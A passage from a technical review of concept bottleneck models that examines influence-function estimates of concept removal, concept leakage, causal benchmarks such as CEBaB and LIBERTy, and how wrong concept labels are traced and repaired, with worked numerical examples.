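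The ablation is also partly circular, because the score estimates how much performance would drop if a concept were removed, and the test is whether removing high-scoring concepts lowers performance. Passing it shows that the estimates are good enough to sort concepts and that the concepts' separate effects don't cancel when they are removed together. F1 scores for sets of up to ten concepts cannot establish Lin and colleagues' stronger claim that the approximation "accurately captures the true causal effect of concepts on the loss landscape".

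A loss of 0.025 for ten concepts averages 0.0025 per concept, about half the spread between retrained CUB models. Part of that spread comes from removing different concepts, but the differences between single concepts must still be small compared with the random variation from training. An overlap of nine in ten is surprisingly high given this noise. It would be easier to explain if every refitted model started from the same random weights and was trained on the images in the same order, which the paper does not specify.

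### How far can the estimate be trusted?

Removing a concept deletes one loss term for every training example. On OAI, that is a tenth of the terms in the concept predictor's loss, and the label predictor also loses one of its ten inputs. Koh and Liang's test on handwritten digits removed only one image out of 55,000. Removing a concept is much closer to the earlier regression with three points, where deleting a point with most of the curvature made the estimates far too small.

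In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) removed large groups of examples from the training data of linear classifiers and compared the predicted effects with the actual ones. The errors were often large, but the predictions correlated well with the actual effects, though the paper also showed that this need not hold in general. The result suggests that influence functions may be more useful for ranking concepts than for measuring the size of their effects, but it concerns models whose loss has a single minimum.

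A deep concept predictor has no such guarantee. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2021) found that influence estimates were fairly accurate for shallow networks but often wrong for deeper ones. Accuracy also depended on the network's design, whether training penalised large weights, and the test example.

In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) found that most of the gap between influence estimates and retraining arose because the comparison model started from scratch, because damping keeps the estimate near the original parameters, and because training had not converged. The linear approximation contributed less. The estimates agreed much better with the result of continuing training from the trained model under a penalty for moving away from it. Grosse and colleagues later adopted this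 interpretation for language models.

For a CBM, this separates the question of what model would have resulted if noise had never been on the concept list from the question of how the present model would change if training continued without it. Both have the same answer for a linear label predictor with a single minimum. But a ResNet-18 retrained from scratch can end up with quite different parameters, even with the same concepts, so an estimate that starts from the present model more naturally answers the second question. Hu and colleagues test it against the answer to the first.

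They also give a mathematical bound on the error for the concept predictor, assuming a convex loss with a penalty of strength $\delta$ on large weights. The bound has two parts. The first covers the failure of the loss to be quadratic. The second is

$$\left( \frac{1}{\delta + \sigma'} + \frac{1}{\delta + \sigma} \right) C \, |M|$$

where $|M|$ is the number of removed concepts, $C$ is the largest gradient of any one concept's loss, and $\sigma'$ and $\sigma$ are the smallest curvatures without and with the removed concepts. This part is too loose to be useful. Applying the same argument to the original, unedited model gives a bound with the same first part and only the first of the two fractions. The guarantee for leaving the model alone is thus tighter than the guarantee for editing it.

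The bound is loose because the derivation adds two inverse matrices where it should subtract one from the other. The difference would be close to zero when a removed concept contributes little curvature. Hu and colleagues note that the bound shrinks as $\delta$ grows, and conclude that stronger regularisation makes the estimate more accurate. But stronger regularisation also shrinks the change they are estimating, so the relative error may not fall.

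When Hu and colleagues removed between 2 and 20 concepts from the bird model, the estimated F1 was usually about 0.0025 below the refitted F1, with exceptions at the concept level. Lin and colleagues report that the two diverge slightly as more concepts are removed, which would be expected because the estimate's single step has to cover a longer distance.

They also tested repeated edits. Starting from a model trained with some deliberately corrupted concepts, they removed about one concept in each of ten rounds, always editing the previous round's model. The edited model stayed below the refitted one throughout, but the gap did not grow. Errors apparently do not build up quickly, at least over ten rounds on one dataset.

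All these comparisons use accuracy or F1 over the whole test set. Two models can each classify 780 of 1,000 birds correctly and still disagree about which ones. If their errors never overlapped, exactly one model would be right on 440 of the birds. Such disagreement matters a great deal to someone who wants to know how a concept influenced one diagnosis, though it hardly matters to a developer who wants a smaller model that works about as well. A suitable test would compare the estimated change in each prediction with the change after refitting, and check whether the two models agree on each image.

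Hu and colleagues measure more than F1 when they remove training examples. They used the same kind of estimate to remove the influence of 200 bird photographs from the model, then ran a membership inference attack, which uses a model's outputs to infer whether an image was in its training set. The average score was 0.0635 for the training images and 0.0495 for images the model had never seen. After the edit, the deleted images scored 0.0521. The edit removed about four fifths of the difference, but without a refitted model for comparison, it is unclear whether the remaining fifth is an error in the estimate.

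The paper does not include a similar test for whether a deleted concept can still be recovered from the encoder or from the other concept values. Such a test would be important for discriminatory concepts, which Lin and colleagues mention as a reason for removal. If patients' sex is visible in an x-ray and correlates with another concept on the list, deleting "sex" from the list does not stop the model from using it. Refitting from scratch might not stop it either, so an edited model could match the refitted one perfectly and still use patients' sex against the developer's wishes.

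## Do the different measures agree on which concept matters most?

The measures often disagree. If two concepts carry nearly the same information, a measure that keeps the model fixed can rank both at the top, while one that refits the model without each concept in turn can rank both at the bottom. Both rankings can be correct, because the first measures how much the existing model relies on a concept and the second measures how much worse a model trained without it would be.

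### One model, two rankings

Suppose a CBM rates restaurants on flavour ($c_1$), freshness ($c_2$) and quiet ($c_3$), with the label predictor

$$y = 0.5c_1 + 0.5c_2 + 0.3c_3$$

where $y$ is the rating relative to the average. Each concept has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Flavour and freshness have a correlation of 0.9, and quiet is independent of both. The true ratings follow the same rule plus some random variation, which adds the same squared error in every case below.

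By weight, and so by CLIF's score for any single review, flavour and freshness lead.

Another measure keeps the model fixed and sets one concept to its mean in every review. When that concept is flavour, each prediction is off by $0.5c_1$, and the average squared difference is 0.25. For quiet, the same calculation gives $0.3^2 = 0.09$.

Now remove flavour and refit the label predictor. Freshness can stand in for most of the missing concept, because the best estimate of $c_1$ from $c_2$ is $0.9c_2$. The weight on freshness therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and the remaining error is $0.5(c_1 - 0.9c_2)$. Its average square is

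$$0.25 \times (1 - 0.9^2) = 0.0475$$

Quiet has no substitute, so removing it still adds 0.09, and the order reverses:

| Measure | Flavour | Freshness | Quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Error added by setting the concept to its mean | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Error added by removing it and refitting | 0.0475 | 0.0475 | 0.09 |

With these weights, the reversal happens whenever the correlation is above 0.8.

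The weight shows how correcting the flavour value of one review would change its rating. Setting flavour to its mean shows how much accuracy the present model would lose if its flavour values became useless, perhaps because reviewers had started to write differently. Removing a concept and refitting the model, the effect of which Hu and colleagues and Lin and colleagues estimate, suits a developer deciding which concept to stop paying annotators for. In this example, the developer should keep the concept "quiet" and could drop either "flavour" or "freshness".

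Removing both overlapping concepts increases the error by 0.95, ten times the sum of the increases from removing each one alone, so scores from removing single concepts are a poor guide to which set of concepts to remove. Overlap may also explain why removing ten random concepts from the bird model made almost no difference.

Shapley values offer a compromise. Here, a concept's Shapley value is the average increase in error when that concept is removed, taken over every order of removing the three concepts and refitting the model after each removal. Flavour and freshness score 0.475 each and quiet scores 0.09, which restores the original ranking and splits credit for the shared information equally. But this method requires fitting a model for every subset of concepts, which means eight models in this example and more than $10^{33}$ for the 112 bird concepts.

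Correlation also makes the weights unreliable. If the weights on flavour and freshness were 0.8 and 0.2, the predictions would change by $0.3(c_1 - c_2)$. The mean squared change is 0.018, less than 2% of the variance of the predictions. With a small or noisy training set, training could produce either model, and freshness ranks below quiet in the second model.

A restaurant owner cannot determine from any of these measures what to improve. If fresh ingredients cause good flavour, raising freshness by one unit might raise flavour by 0.9 and the rating by $0.5 + 0.45 = 0.95$. If a skilled chef causes both, the same increase in freshness might raise the rating by only 0.5. The correlation between freshness and flavour is 0.9 in either case, so distinguishing the two cases requires data in which someone deliberately changed one thing.

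### Edited reviews as ground truth

The reviews in CEBaB provide such data for text. Because crowdworkers rewrote each review to change one aspect and keep the rest, a researcher can run a model on both versions and subtract:

$$\text{effect} = N(x_{\text{edited}}) - N(x_{\text{original}})$$

Here $N(x)$ is the model's output for text $x$. In the four-star review that praised the lobster and complained about the waiter, adding a complaint about noise lowered the human rating to three stars. If a model's prediction falls from 4.2 to 3.5, the measured effect of noise on that model is −0.7. Averaging over many pairs of original and edited reviews gives the effect for the whole dataset. For 99% of the edits, a majority of the labellers gave the changed aspect the label the editor had aimed for.

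Abraham and colleagues measured these effects for a version of BERT that they had trained to predict star ratings without a concept bottleneck:

| Aspect | Human ratings, negative to positive | BERT, negative to positive | BERT, positive to unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | +1.84 | +1.90 | −0.82 |
| Service | +0.98 | +1.42 | −0.45 |
| Ambiance | +0.93 | +1.27 | −0.50 |
| Noise | +0.72 | +0.75 | −0.23 |

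BERT reacts more strongly to service (1.42) than people do (0.98). A good explanation of BERT should report 1.42, since its purpose is to describe the model, including its errors.

The ranking also depends on the kind of edit. Service has a larger effect than ambiance when a complaint turns into praise, but a slightly smaller one when praise is removed. A linear label predictor with a single value per concept uses the same weight for each concept in both edits, so it can reproduce this pattern only if the concept values move by different amounts.

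In a CBM, the measured effect depends on both the concept predictor and the label predictor. The earlier rule gave food a weight of 2 and service a weight of 1. Suppose that changing a food complaint into praise raises the food value by 0.7, and also raises the service value by 0.2 because the whole review sounds happier. The rating rises by $2 \times 0.7 + 1 \times 0.2 = 1.6$ stars. The food weight accounts for 1.4 of this, and the other 0.2 comes from a mistake in the concept predictor. Comparing weights with measured effects would expose such mistakes.

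In 2022, Abraham and colleagues used the edited pairs to compare six methods that estimate the effect of a concept. They also used a simple baseline. To estimate how the model's output would change if the food in a review became bad, they found another review with bad food but the same service, ambiance and noise labels. They then took the difference between the model's outputs for the two reviews. They scored each method on the direction of its estimates, their size, and both together. No method beat the baseline on any of these scores, and only two matched it on any.

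One of the six, TCAV, is close to concept sensitivity. It finds a direction inside the network that separates texts with and without a concept, then takes the derivative of the output along that direction. TCAV never matched the baseline, but the baseline used information about which way each edit changed the concept, and TCAV did not. A CBM might do better because its training assigns a unit to each concept, which removes the need to find a direction.

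### A benchmark with a known causal graph

CEBaB has only four aspects, and its reviews are short. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) is a successor with longer texts and at least eight concepts in each of its three datasets. The tasks are to predict whether a nurse will experience violence at work, to diagnose a disease from a forum post, and to judge a job applicant from a personal statement.

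Each dataset starts from a structural causal model, a set of equations for how concepts affect one another. The researchers use the equations to generate concept values, and GPT-4o writes a text from these values, a persona and a template. To make the counterfactual, they change one concept, use the equations to update every concept that depends on it, and have GPT-4o write a new text with the same persona and template. In the dataset of job applicants, gender affects an applicant's quality only through concepts such as education and work experience, so changing gender can also change those concepts. This resolves the ambiguity about freshness and flavour, because the equations specify which concept causes which.

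They also introduce order-faithfulness, which measures how often a method correctly identifies which of two concept changes to the same text has the larger effect on the score of each possible answer. Guessing would be right about half the time. The best of the eight methods they tested averaged 0.74. It works like CEBaB's baseline but looks for similar texts using a language model fine-tuned for the same task. Asking a language model to write the counterfactual averaged 0.49, no better than guessing.

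Toker and colleagues also compared rankings of concepts over whole datasets. They show three cases in detail, and each method missed at least one of the three most important concepts in at least one case. For a model that predicts workplace violence, the top three were gender, department and age, and the best method replaced department with seniority.

The benchmark's weaknesses include its synthetic texts and its equations, which are plausible but not meant as a true account of hiring or disease. The choice of ground truth also affects which method wins. Counterfactuals written by a language model beat the matching methods on CEBaB but lost to them on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit a short review, which helps on CEBaB but not when a change has to pass through a causal graph.

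Their results also show that a concept's effect on a model's predictions can differ greatly from its effect in the data. In the equations for workplace violence, changing gender has an effect of 1.27 on the outcome. It had an effect of 1.31 on the predictions of a small Qwen model they fine-tuned on the data, but only 0.23 on those of a Llama model without fine-tuning. An accurate concept score for gender in the Llama model should therefore be low, even though gender has a large effect in the data.

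### Testing influence methods this way

We found no test of a concept-level influence method on either benchmark. None of the eight methods in LIBERTy is an influence function or a CBM. Kowal and colleagues evaluated their method on other benchmarks. It scores training data rather than a concept's effect on an answer, so edited reviews would not test it directly.

Sun and colleagues had most of the data they needed to compare the CLIF ranking with one based on edited texts. CEBaB sets aside 3,361 texts for validation and testing, including both originals and their edits, and the CLIF experiments used 3,358. They could have run their Llama CBM on each original and its edit, ranked food, service, ambiance and noise by how much the predicted rating changed, and compared the result with the CLIF ranking. The other nine concepts couldn't be compared this way because they have no edited pairs.

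Such a test should also include the label predictor's weights for comparison. CLIF's scores have an arbitrary scale, so order-faithfulness would suit them better than a comparison of sizes. But for single reviews, CLIF and plain sensitivity would get the same order-faithfulness. We could tell whether self-influence adds anything only from a ranking averaged over many reviews.

Removal-and-refitting scores should be compared with a model that someone has actually refitted without the concept, as Hu and colleagues did. Edited reviews would be the wrong test. In the three-concept example, an edit that improves only the flavour changes the rating according to flavour's weight of 0.5, regardless of how well freshness could replace flavour in a refitted model. A removal score of 0.0475 would therefore look wrong even though it is exact.

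### Does the score belong to the named concept?

All these measures assume that the value labelled "flavour" contains information about flavour and little else. Leakage breaks this assumption. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a CBM that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under a microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but this is not one of the concepts. If the biopsy contains hints of spread, the model can learn to encode them in the grade value.

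Suppose doctors give a certain drug only when a tumour is high-grade and has also spread. Write $g$ for high grade and $s$ for spread, each 0 or 1, and suppose the model computes

$$\text{grade value} = 0.8g + 0.2s, \qquad \text{output} = 10 \times \text{grade value}$$

and recommends the drug if the output is above 9. The four possible grade values are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1. Rounding them always gives the correct grade, so concept accuracy is 100%, and the recommendation is always right too.

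But the concept score for grade is too high. The weight is 10, although going from low to high grade adds only 8 to the output, and the other 2 come from spread. Removing the grade concept and refitting the model would have the same problem, because that would also remove the information about spread.

An accurate intervention can also make a correct prediction wrong. A patient with a high-grade tumour that has not spread gets a grade value of 0.8 and an output of 8, so the model correctly advises against the drug. If a pathologist confirms the high grade by setting the value to 1, the output rises to 10 and the model wrongly recommends the drug, because in the label predictor a grade value of 1 also indicates that the cancer has spread.

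*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model that classifies people as male or female and encodes the name of a basketball team in the concept "young".

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes such cases to the training loss. The concept loss rewards each value for predicting its concept but does not penalise it for encoding other information. In the worst case, one value could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

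The paper tests this by leaving known features off the concept list and trying to recover them. One classifier predicts the missing feature from the true concepts alone, and another also uses the model's internal values. The difference between their results shows how much extra information those values carry. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes in which the task is to name an object's shape, a CBM's internal values removed 18% of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours. They also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the scene's orientation, which shows that a model can keep extra information even when it doesn't help with the task.

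### Penalising the extra information

The paper's remedy is the minimal CBM, which adds a third term to the loss. For concepts that are either present or absent, the loss is, up to constants,

$$L_Y + \beta \sum_j L_{C_j} + \gamma \sum_j (z_j - t_j)^2$$

where $z_j$ is the internal value for concept $j$, and the target $t_j$ is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This is a form of information bottleneck, a penalty on whatever a value reveals about the input beyond its concept. In the biopsy example, all high-grade tumours would have the same target whether or not they had spread, so the gap between 0.8 and 1 would shrink. The model also adds random noise to each value, which makes small remaining differences hard to use. Interventions become simpler too, because a person who corrects a concept can set its value to 3 or −3.

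With a strong penalty, the measured leakage of task-related features fell to zero on Shapes3D and MPI3D, another set of images with known features. It fell much less on natural photographs, from 18.5% to 17.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 3.8% to 2.4% on the birds. Some of the remaining leakage may come from errors in predicting the concepts, since concept accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only 85% and the pattern of errors can reveal something about the image.

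Accuracy on the task shows how much the leaked information had contributed:

| Dataset | Standard CBM | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 78.3% | 73.5% |

On MPI3D, the listed concepts carry little information about the answer, yet the standard CBM is almost always right. A concept-level score for that model would divide credit for its accuracy among concepts that contributed very little to it.

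The Shapes3D results also show that the leakage measure is incomplete. With the weak penalty, leakage was only 2.5%, but accuracy was still 100%, compared with 30% under the strong penalty. The measure covers floor and wall colour, so it would not detect a model that encodes the object's shape directly in its concept values.

On CIFAR-10 and the bird dataset, correcting many concepts in a standard CBM could increase its error, while minimal CBMs with a weak or medium penalty generally benefited most from corrections.

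*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage is not always a fault, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. A model recognising reptiles without a concept for scales must either get the missing information from elsewhere or make more mistakes. The paper calls leakage benign if the model remains accurate and still responds well to corrections. It proposes training models to predict well when a person has set every concept to its true value.

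That training could prevent the error with the pathologist, but it wouldn't make the concept score accurate. A model could ignore leaked information when somebody intervenes and use it when nobody does, so its score for grade would still include the effect of spread. In reply to a similar worry, Espinosa Zarlenga points out that no model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete concept list. But in a model without leakage, the gap shows up as lower accuracy, while a leaky model attributes the effect of the missing concepts to the wrong concept.

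### How to measure leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect the problem, as the biopsy example shows. Parisini and colleagues propose a score for each concept that compares what the predicted value and the true label reveal about the answer:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0, \; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i, y) - I(c_i, y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

CTL stands for concepts-task leakage. $H(y)$ is the uncertainty about the answer, and $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the biopsy example, suppose half the tumours are high-grade and half have spread, independently of each other. The uncertainty about treatment is then 0.81 bits. Knowing the true grade reduces it by 0.31 bits, while knowing the model's grade value reduces it by all 0.81. The leakage score is therefore $0.50/0.81$, or about 0.62.

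A second score, for interconcept leakage, compares how much information two predicted concepts share with how much their true labels share. This leakage can change how concepts rank by the error their removal adds. If the labels for flavour and freshness had a correlation of only 0.7, removing flavour from a model that used the true labels would add an error of 0.1275, more than the 0.09 for quiet. If leakage raises the correlation between the predicted values to 0.9, removing flavour adds only 0.0475, so it ranks below quiet.

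To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained pairs of models with nearly identical accuracy and then replaced every predicted concept with its true value. In one pair, both models had perfect accuracy on the concepts and the task. After the replacement, one model's task accuracy was still perfect and the other's fell by 67 percentage points. The leakage scores differed between the two models. Across eight datasets and variants, the correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84, with the lowest value on photographs of skin lesions. CTL is therefore a useful warning but not a precise measurement, especially on medical images.

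Other measures rely on similar comparisons. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question* starts with the concepts least related to the answer and checks whether their learned versions predict the answer better than their true labels do. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) tested an information-based measure mainly on synthetic data and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate the information.

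A model can have a low leakage score even when its concepts don't explain its answer. *Measuring What Matters* reports a CTL of 0.052 for a standard CBM and only 0.002 for an energy-based CBM (also abbreviated ECBM, but unrelated to the editable models of Hu and colleagues). The energy-based model scores low because it predicts the answer from the image rather than from its concepts. A concept-level score for this model could be free of leakage and still be of little use in explaining how the model reached its answer.

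Sun and colleagues do not discuss leakage, although joint training and continuous concept values both encourage it. Parisini and colleagues found that leakage grows as the weight on the concept loss falls, and that continuous values can carry extra information when the true labels are only yes or no. Anyone with the trained Llama model could use CEBaB's human labels to calculate a leakage score for each of the four aspects and see which CLIF scores to distrust.

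## How can concept-level influence help find and repair the cause of a wrong decision?

Correcting a concept value by hand can show which concept led a CBM to a wrong answer. Concept-label influence can then estimate how the model would change if somebody corrected the training labels behind the error and refitted it. But neither method can show whether a label is wrong, so a person still has to check the labels.

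The diagnosis below follows one misrated restaurant review. It combines steps from several papers, none of which tests the whole sequence.

### Checking the concept values

A reviewer gives four stars and writes, "Superb risotto, and you could hear a pin drop all evening." The model predicts 3.6 stars. Its food value fits the review, but its noise value is 0.9, which indicates a loud room. The weight on noise is −0.5, so lowering the noise value to 0.1 raises the prediction by $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$, to 4.0. A value of 0.1 is safer than 0 if the model usually returns 0.1 for quiet rooms, because the label predictor learned from such values.

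A correction has to fit the review's text as well as its rating, so reaching the right rating does not prove that noise was the problem. If service has a weight of 1, raising its value from 0.5 to 0.9 would also have added 0.4 stars, but the review does not mention service.

When Koh and colleagues tested interventions in 2020, they simulated a human expert by replacing the model's predicted concepts with the recorded labels. On the x-rays, they corrected concepts in a fixed order chosen on validation data. On the birds, they corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, in random order and only for parts visible in the photograph. Accuracy improved a lot, but only after several groups of corrections. They called the bird results optimistic because the simulated expert never made a mistake and every bird of a species had the same labels.

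In a later study, *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) trained a similar model on the birds and compared several ways of choosing which concepts to correct first. Correcting ten random concepts raised accuracy from 74.3% to 76.8%, while correcting the ten most uncertain raised it to 87.0%. Choosing the concepts that contributed most to the answer worked less well than choosing the most uncertain. A concept's influence shows how much an error in it would affect the answer, but not how likely an error is.

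Ranking concepts by uncertainty can miss confident mistakes, however. The noise value of 0.9 in the pin-drop review is wrong but confident, so it would rank behind a concept with a value of 0.6. A reader who compares every value with the review would catch it, but this takes longer with 112 concepts than with three.

### Which part of the model is at fault?

Correcting the noise value fixes the rating, so the fault probably lies in the concept predictor. If all the concept values had matched the review and the rating had still been wrong, the label predictor might have had the wrong weights, or the concept list might have lacked something that mattered to the reviewer.

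To tell a faulty label predictor from a missing concept, one can look up training reviews with the same concept labels. If their ratings are similar to each other but differ from the prediction, the label predictor is at fault. If their ratings vary widely, the listed concepts cannot explain the difference, and reading the reviews may reveal a missing concept such as price. Some variation will always remain because two people can rate the same meal differently.

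For a whole test set, correcting every concept shows how much of the error comes from the concept predictor. Park and colleagues did this for models trained on bird labels that they had flipped at random with a fixed probability:

| Concept labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy | After correcting the ten most uncertain concepts | After correcting all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
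| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 87.0% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 82.0% | 95.7% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 10.7% | 53.1% |

With 20% of the labels flipped, the model misidentified about half the birds, but only 4.3% when given the true concept values, so nearly all its errors came from the concept predictor. With 40% flipped, it still misidentified 46.9% of the birds after every concept had been corrected. The label predictor was therefore also making errors, which intervening on the concepts cannot repair.

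This test has two weaknesses. Leakage can make an accurate correction harmful, as in the biopsy example. The effect of a correction also depends on the form of the label predictor. On the x-rays, Koh and colleagues found that corrections helped a linear label predictor less than they helped a small three-layer network, although the two had been about equally accurate beforehand. They could not explain the difference.

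### What wrong concept labels do

In the table, concept accuracy falls slightly and species accuracy falls much more. Each bird has 112 concept values, so the three concept accuracies correspond to about 4, 9 and 16 wrong values per bird.

The errors were also concentrated in a minority of concepts. For each species, Park and colleagues called a concept susceptible if its accuracy fell by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts met this definition. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66% on the susceptible concepts and 99% on the rest. With 40% flipped, accuracy on the susceptible concepts fell to 40%, which is worse than chance, but stayed at 99% on the rest.

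In 189 of the 200 species, the susceptible concepts included the five that mattered most, as measured by their weights in the label predictor. Park and colleagues suggest that label noise harms rare concepts most. If only 5% of birds have a feature and 20% of labels are flipped, 23% of birds are labeled "present", and only about one in six of those labels is right. A model that learns little from such labels may predict "absent" by default. That would be correct for most concepts but wrong for the distinctive features of a species, which could explain why accuracy fell below 50%.

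Wrong labels can distort concept-level scores as well as predictions. In the model for one sparrow, the order of the most important concepts hardly changed when 20% of the labels were flipped. With 40% flipped, informative concepts such as a grey back lost most of their weight, and irrelevant ones gained weight. Someone using these weights to diagnose the model would start with the wrong concepts.

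The damage varies between datasets. On AwA2, a collection of animal photographs, flipping 20% of the labels lowered accuracy only from 86.5% to 82.3%, but flipping 40% lowered it to 41.9%. ChatGPT's labels for CEBaB suggest that error rates of 20% to 30% are realistic for labels written by a language model. But a language model's errors are unlikely to be random. It may misread the same phrase every time, and Park and colleagues' main experiments do not cover such systematic errors.

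Changing the training method helps a little. Park and colleagues tried sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for parameters where the loss stays low even if they change slightly. With 20% of the bird labels flipped, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 54.2%. It rose slightly more with clean labels, so on the birds the method seems to improve training in general rather than protect specifically against wrong labels. But on AwA2, the gain grew from 1.3 to 4.7 points as the share of wrong labels increased.

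In *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization*, Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues (2025) replace the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts with one adapted from preference optimisation, a way of training language models on pairs of better and worse answers. They report that the new loss is less sensitive to wrong labels and did better on three real datasets, with and without added errors.

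### Tracing the error to training labels

Suppose ten training reviews contain the phrase "hear a pin drop", and the annotators labelled nine of the restaurants loud. Eight of those labels are wrong, but the ninth is right because that reviewer could hear a pin drop only until the band started. A concept predictor that learns the average label for the phrase returns a noise value of 0.9.

Hu and colleagues estimate the effect of correcting such labels. Let $S$ be the set of labels to correct, where the label of concept $j$ on example $i$ changes from $c_{ij}$ to $\tilde{c}_{ij}$. The new parameters of the concept predictor are approximately

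$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \hat\theta - H^{-1} \sum_{(i,j) \in S} \Big( \nabla L_j(x_i, \tilde{c}_{ij}) - \nabla L_j(x_i, c_{ij}) \Big)$$

where $H$ is the Hessian of the concept loss, summed over the training set. The difference in brackets removes the old label's pull on the parameters and adds the new label's.

In the example, suppose the predictor has one parameter for the phrase and the loss is half the squared error. Changing a label from 1 to 0 changes the gradient by 1, and the ten reviews give a Hessian of 10, so each correction lowers the noise value by 0.1. Correcting all eight labels lowers it from 0.9 to 0.1, the same value that refitting would give. The estimate is exact because the Hessian for squared error depends only on the inputs, which a correction does not change. Deleting a review would change the Hessian, as in the example with three points, so the estimate for a deletion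 is approximate. For a deep network with a different loss, the estimate for a correction is also approximate.

Concept-label influence can also reveal memorised wrong labels that training-example influence can miss. If a model predicts a wrong label with a probability of 0.99, the gradient of the loss is close to zero, so the example appears to have little influence. Concept-label influence instead uses the difference between the gradients for the recorded and corrected labels. With binary cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no concepts, the predicted probability cancels out of this difference. This leaves the change in the label times the gradient of the concept's logit, which need not be small.

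To look for the cause of one error, a developer could calculate how much reversing each training label would change the noise value of the misrated review, and then check the labels with the largest effects. In the example, the nine "loud" labels tie for the largest effect, and one of them is correct. Influence gives the developer a short list of labels to check but does not show which are wrong. Hu and colleagues say that influence functions are useful for identifying mislabelled data, but their formula assumes that the wrong labels and their corrections are already known.

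Disagreement with a second model can also reveal wrong labels. *Hide and Seek* (2026) used SigLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space, to separate images with and without each concept in the Broden dataset. The separation failed for some concepts, and when the researchers looked at the images, they found that the labels were wrong and SigLIP had represented the concepts correctly.

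### Making the correction last

The corrected concept predictor returns new values for the training reviews, so the label predictor needs an update as well. Hu and colleagues estimate it with

$$w_{\text{new}} = \hat w - H_Y^{-1} \sum_i \Big( \nabla_w L_Y(\hat w;\, c'_i, y_i) - \nabla_w L_Y(\hat w;\, \hat{c}_i, y_i) \Big)$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ are the old concept values, $c'_i$ are the new ones, and $H_Y$ is the Hessian of the answer loss, calculated with the old values.

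An example with noise as the only concept shows what this step adds. Suppose that a loud room really lowers a rating by 0.6 stars, and that the training set contains another 50 reviews with a noise value of 0.9 and 50 with 0.1, all accurate on average. The ten pin-drop reviews mostly describe quiet rooms but have a noise value of 0.9, so they make loud rooms look less unpleasant than they are, and the fitted weight is −0.5. After the correction, refitting gives −0.6. The formula gives −0.583, slightly short of that because it uses the Hessian from before the correction.

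The misrated review gains 0.4 stars, as it did with the intervention, but later pin-drop reviews now also get the right noise value. Refitting the label predictor lowers predictions for restaurants that really are loud by 0.08 stars and makes them more accurate.

The other remedy that Hu and colleagues suggest is to add the misrated review to the training data with the right label. This would lower the noise value only from 0.9 to 0.82, because the eight wrong labels would still be there. The remedy suits errors caused by too few training examples of a phrase.

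### How well does the repair work?

Hu and colleagues tested the edit by choosing 3% of the training examples at random and changing one concept label on each. On the x-rays, F1 was 0.8825 after retraining and 0.8808 after the edit, which took 2.4 minutes instead of almost five hours. On the birds, the scores were 0.7971 and 0.7963.

Editing one label on 3% of the examples changes only 0.3% of all concept labels for the x-rays and less than 0.03% for the birds, so a model left unchanged would probably have scored about the same. The direct version, without EK-FAC, again did worse, scoring 0.7699 on the birds, so an inaccurate inverse can do more harm than a few wrong labels.

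Lin and colleagues ran a more demanding test, in which they deliberately damaged the bird data and then repaired the model. They damaged the data in three ways: flipping the labels of 10% of the concepts for part of the training set, giving 10% of the photographs the wrong species, and flipping 10% of the individual concept labels. The wrong species labels did the most damage. After the edit removed those photographs, accuracy rose from about 0.773 to 0.796 and F1 from about 0.769 to 0.782. When individual concept labels had been flipped, the edited model's F1 was within 0.003 of the retrained model's.

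The researchers write that they "identified the noisy components", but they do not report how many errors a search found. They had inserted the errors themselves and already knew their locations, so the experiment tests the repair but provides no evidence that influence can locate the errors. Sun and colleagues also knew where the errors were in CLIF's test with mislabelled reviews, because they had inserted them.

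Lin and colleagues also claim that the edit keeps over 99% of the improvement from retraining. Retraining improved the score by 0.023, so the edited model would have to score within about 0.0002 of the retrained one. The gaps they report are much larger. The claim would be plausible if it referred to 99% of the retrained model's score.

Lin and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Park and colleagues. Both find that wrong species labels do limited harm, which Park and colleagues attribute to the label predictor, a single linear layer with too little capacity to memorise many wrong labels. But the two papers differ on wrong concept labels. Park and colleagues found that flipping 10% of them lowered accuracy on the birds by 16.6%, or at least 12 percentage points, whereas Lin and colleagues saw less damage from wrong concept labels than from wrong species labels. One possible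 reason is the majority vote that gives every bird of a species the same concept labels. If Lin and colleagues flipped the labels before this vote, it would have removed nearly all the errors, but they do not say whether they did.

Lin and colleagues also ran their test of ten successive edits on wrong species labels and wrong concept labels. With wrong species labels, the final model's accuracy was within 0.002 of a retrained model's. They still recommend occasional full retraining after large changes.

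### When the labels are right

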